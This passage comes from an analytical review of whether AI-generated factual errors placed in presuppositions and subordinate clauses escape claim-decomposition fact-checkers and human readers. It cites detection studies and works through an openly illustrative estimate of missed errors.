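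However, models also tend to add participial clauses at the end of a sentence. In "He moved to Paris in 1950, becoming the director of the Louvre," the last six words are a subordinate clause, so an error there would be in the background. The higher error rate at the ends of sentences is therefore compatible with either answer. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) also examines position, but only the order of the words within a false phrase.

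The gap in the evidence exists partly because researchers often rewrite an answer as a list of simple claims before checking it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) notes that this breaks the link between the claims and the original words. For example, if "Venus, which has a moon, is the hottest planet" is split into "Venus has a moon" and "Venus is the hottest planet", the list no longer shows that the claim about the moon was in a subordinate clause.

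In *Enoki*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) collected answers from seven models, averaging about 5,700 characters each, and labelled 3,990 of them. The labels in the resulting dataset, EnokiQA, keep the link between each claim and the words that express it, so it may be the best available starting point for a count by grammatical position.

The labels aren't yet reliable enough for a precise count, though. One model extracted the claims and another checked them against a Wikipedia article. When two people labelled 100 of the answers by hand, they agreed on about 80% of the characters, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Rykov and colleagues compared the automatic labels with the human ones using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. The automatic labels scored 0.87 for identifying the sentences with errors but only 0.57 for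 identifying the words, which determine whether an error is in the background.

Human annotators could also overlook false background claims, as other readers do. A count of background errors based on their labels would then be too low.

### One sentence through claim decomposition

Many automatic fact-checkers use claim decomposition, which means splitting a text into single statements and checking each one. Suppose an AI model writes, "The moon of Venus, which Galileo discovered in 1610, is too faint to see without a telescope." A typical program, such as the one in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), first prepares the sentence and then splits it:

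1. Selection: the program keeps the sentence because it contains something that can be checked.
2. Decontextualisation: the program makes the sentence understandable on its own. If the sentence had begun with "It", the program would have replaced this with "The moon of Venus".
3. Decomposition: the program produces "Galileo discovered the moon of Venus in 1610" and "The moon of Venus is too faint to see without a telescope."
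4. Verification: the program, or a separate one, compares each statement with the evidence.

Splitting handles the non-restrictive clause well, because it moves Galileo's discovery from the background into its own main clause. But both new statements still presuppose, rather than assert, that Venus has a moon.

A model could add "Venus has a moon" to the list, because the original sentence implies it. The usual instructions don't call for this, and some discourage it. The instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025) forbid any information the text doesn't explicitly state. *CREDENCE* (2026) lists four requirements for a good decomposition: each claim should make at most one assertion, and together the claims should cover the sentence's meaning, keep everything it names and avoid repetition. The two statements about the moon of Venus arguably meet all four.

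Published examples also leave presuppositions in place. The instructions in *DecMetrics* (2025) show how to split a sentence about an actress called Ash into claims. One of them is "Ash is known for her comedic timing", which presupposes that she has comedic timing. A checker could confirm from reviews that people praise her timing, but the list has no separate claim that it is good.

Decomposition can even create a presupposition. *CLATTER* (2025) splits the phrase "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into claims such as "the motorcycle is blue" and "the motorcycle is parked". The original phrase introduced the motorcycle with "a". The new claims all take the motorcycle or the doors for granted, and none of them states that there is a motorcycle. (Another claim on the list is "the doors are paint", so splitting can also garble the meaning.)

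Verification may still catch a false presupposition that remains after the answer is split into claims. If the evidence includes a statement that Venus has no moon, a careful program should reject both claims about its moon. If the evidence doesn't mention the subject, the program should at least mark them as unsupported. But the program may check only a claim's main point and miss the presupposition.

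Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, give the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A program might check whether any Bollywood film won that year without checking whether there were any Oscars in 1928 (the first ceremony was in 1929). Roy Dipta and Ferraro turn the claim into questions and then remove the questions' presuppositions. "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" becomes three questions: whether there was an Oscar in 1928, if so whether a Bollywood film won it, and which film that was. For the Venus sentence, the first question would be whether Venus has a moon.

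A program that rejects the claim may still mark the wrong words. Enoki, the checker that Rykov and colleagues developed along with their dataset, builds up a claim in stages. If an answer describes enoki as a mushroom from northern China but the evidence mentions only China, the checker can accept "China" and mark "northern" as unsupported. When a claim fails, it normally marks the new part of the object, which comes after the verb. In "The moon of Venus is too faint to see", it would probably highlight "too faint to see", and a user might conclude that the moon was brighter than the answer suggested, although Venus has no moon.

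### Claims that get lost or distorted

Tests suggest that programs that break a text into separate claims seldom distort those claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misrepresented its answer, and another 13 were accurate but hard to understand out of context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) found that 99% of the claims extracted by a program called Claimify followed from the source text.

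These results don't show that the lists include presuppositions. "The moon of Venus is too faint to see" follows from the source text and would pass both tests, even if the list never separately states that Venus has a moon. Both studies also looked for claims that the programs had left out, but this check can catch a missing presupposition only if the person or program doing it notices the presupposition.

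Roy Dipta and Ferraro measured omissions by comparing their questions with an existing list of the claims in Wikipedia sentences. Using another language model to judge coverage, they found that the questions covered 87% to 89% of the claims. The list came from ordinary decomposition, so it may also have left out presuppositions.

Some programs omit claims by design. The one in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) extracts at most four claims per sentence and ten per answer. If an answer contains 20 claims, at least half go unchecked unless the program combines several into one. The instructions don't specify which claims to leave out, but a model that lists the most prominent ones first would tend to drop background claims. They also tell the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong, so that it doesn't correct an error before anyone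 checks it.

Removing presuppositions has so far improved accuracy only slightly. Roy Dipta and Ferraro's main results contain nine comparisons across different datasets and instructions. Their full method, which breaks a claim into questions and removes the presuppositions from them, was more accurate than a model without the questions in all nine, by 0.7 to 6.6 percentage points. Most of the gain came from breaking the claim into questions. Removing the presuppositions from those questions raised accuracy in six comparisons, by at most one point, made no difference in one and lowered accuracy in two, by up to 1.8 points. They describe the improvement as consistent, but their figures don't support that.

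This isn't a strong test of the idea, because they measured accuracy on all claims, and probably few of those contained a false presupposition. They also didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. A better test would use claims that are false only because of what they presuppose, such as the one about the 1928 Oscar.

Checkers can also mark suspicious words directly, without first splitting the text into claims. When Huang and Lane had GPT-5-mini do this, it marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 false passages in their collection, or 75%. Another model, GPT-5.4, examined the 2,524 missed passages and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. If that is right, GPT-5-mini found about 89% of the real errors, though nobody checked GPT-5.4's verdicts. The figure also doesn't penalise excessive marking. A program can catch more errors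 by marking more text, and GPT-5-mini often marked more than the annotators had. Most of the genuine misses were subtle, such as an overgeneralisation or an unsupported detail. Huang and Lane didn't separate presupposed errors from asserted ones, so we don't know whether GPT-5-mini missed presupposed errors more often.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a truth-preserving split may lose what the original wording implied. Presuppositions can also go unchecked, even when a program preserves them in every claim on its list.

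### What readers of AI answers notice

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people, chosen to represent the US population, and found high awareness that AI answers contain mistakes. Many respondents said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other sources online.

The survey shows what people say they do, not how many errors they catch. Someone who wants to check an answer also has to choose what to look up. A reader who searches for whether the moon of Venus is visible through binoculars is still assuming that Venus has a moon, and a chatbot asked the same question may not correct them.

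*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) comes closer to measuring detection. Experts evaluated models' answers to scholarly questions, first without guidance and then with a list of error types. Without guidance, they rarely caught invented details in citations, and one expert did so only because the error was in the expert's own name. With the list, they identified particular kinds of invented content much more readily, and these became some of the errors they reported most often.

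A citation is usually a background claim. A writer who puts "(Smith, 2019)" after a statement about Venus takes for granted, rather than asserts, that Smith published something relevant in 2019. The experts' difficulty therefore fits the view that people check background claims less, but a simpler explanation is that experts can often judge a statement about their own field from memory and usually have to look up a citation to check it.

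In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), some students said that models' wrong answers were sophisticated and convincing, and that errors seemed harder to detect in more complex subjects. These are impressions, and they can't include errors the students never noticed.

None of these three studies compared errors in main clauses with errors in the background, though the experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put the same error into AI answers about familiar subjects, in a main clause for some readers and in a definite description or subordinate clause for others, then ask all of them whether they knew the correct fact.

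### An illustrative estimate

Until somebody runs that experiment, we can use the older detection rates to see how the parts fit together. The number of errors that readers miss in an average answer depends on three things:

missed errors = sum over positions of (number of claims × error rate × (1 − detection rate))

Suppose an answer contains 12 claims in main clauses and 8 in the background, and that 5% of the claims in each position are false. Suppose also that readers catch 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in the background, as Baker and Wagner's students did with main and subordinate clauses. Then:

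- Main clauses: 12 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.120 missed errors per answer.
- Background: 8 × 0.05 × 0.31 = 0.124 missed errors per answer.

On these assumptions, readers miss about one error for every four answers. Background claims make up 40% of all claims but account for about 51% of the missed errors. The numbers of claims and the 5% error rate are invented, so this illustrates the method and is not a finding about AI models. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

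| Assumption changed | Missed in main clauses | Missed in the background | Background share of missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.124 | 51% |
| 10% of background claims are false | 0.120 | 0.248 | 67% |
| 2.5% of background claims are false | 0.120 | 0.062 | 34% |
| Readers catch 80% of errors in both positions | 0.120 | 0.080 | 40% |
| Readers catch 91% in main clauses and 66% in the background | 0.054 | 0.136 | 72% |
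| Readers catch nothing | 0.600 | 0.400 | 40% |

Background claims account for two thirds of the missed errors if they are false twice as often as assertions, but only one third if they are false half as often. Nobody has measured the two error rates separately, and there are reasons to expect either one to be higher. The beginnings of sentences in the ChatGPT biographies had few errors, which suggests that models make fewer mistakes in what they presuppose. But a model that often adds details in participial clauses may add details it has little information about.

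The detection rates of 91% and 66% come from the French experiment that used clefts to move the focus of Moses sentences. The result could change by that much if an answer's main point stood out as clearly as the focus of a cleft, but main clauses in ordinary prose seldom do.

The formula also predicts that AI writing style has a small effect on how many errors readers miss. Suppose a human writer puts 16 of the same 20 claims in main clauses and 4 in the background. At a 5% error rate and the original detection rates, readers would miss 0.222 errors per answer, compared with 0.244 for the AI version. Doubling the number of background claims thus raises missed errors by about 10%. Halving the model's error rate would cut its missed errors by 50%, while rewriting its sentences to match the human's would cut them by about 9%.

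The calculation is too simple because it treats every claim as separately true or false. Venus has no moon, so an answer that describes its moon's size, colour and orbit makes several faulty claims that all rest on one mistake. Readers will probably reject all of these claims if they notice the mistake, and may accept them all if they don't.

### Why the detection rates may not transfer

Baker and Wagner's students were told to look for errors, but people who use a chatbot usually want an answer and may read it quickly. A warning doubled detection of the Montana error, so unwarned readers probably miss far more than the table's first row suggests. If they caught only 40% of the errors in main clauses and 20% of those in the background, they would miss 0.68 errors per answer, nearly three times as many as in that row. Background errors would make up 47% of the missed errors, slightly less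 than before, because readers would also miss most of the errors in main clauses.

The 80% and 69% also exclude errors about facts that a student didn't know. People often ask a chatbot about something because they don't know it. Without other sources, they can't catch a plausible error, whether it is presupposed or asserted, as in the last row of the table. Grammar may still affect which claims they look up.

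The students also read short paragraphs on familiar subjects, whereas an AI answer may be much longer and its errors may be subtler. The background errors in those paragraphs were all in non-restrictive clauses, but those in AI answers could be in definite descriptions, participial clauses or citations. The cartoon experiment tested definite descriptions, but its scores can't be converted into a detection rate.

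Readers' opinion of the source could raise or lower the rates. In the eyewitness experiments, people accepted fewer false presuppositions from a source they had reason to distrust. Users who know that chatbots make mistakes may be similarly careful, at least about subjects where they expect errors. Those who have had many correct answers from the same chatbot may stop checking.
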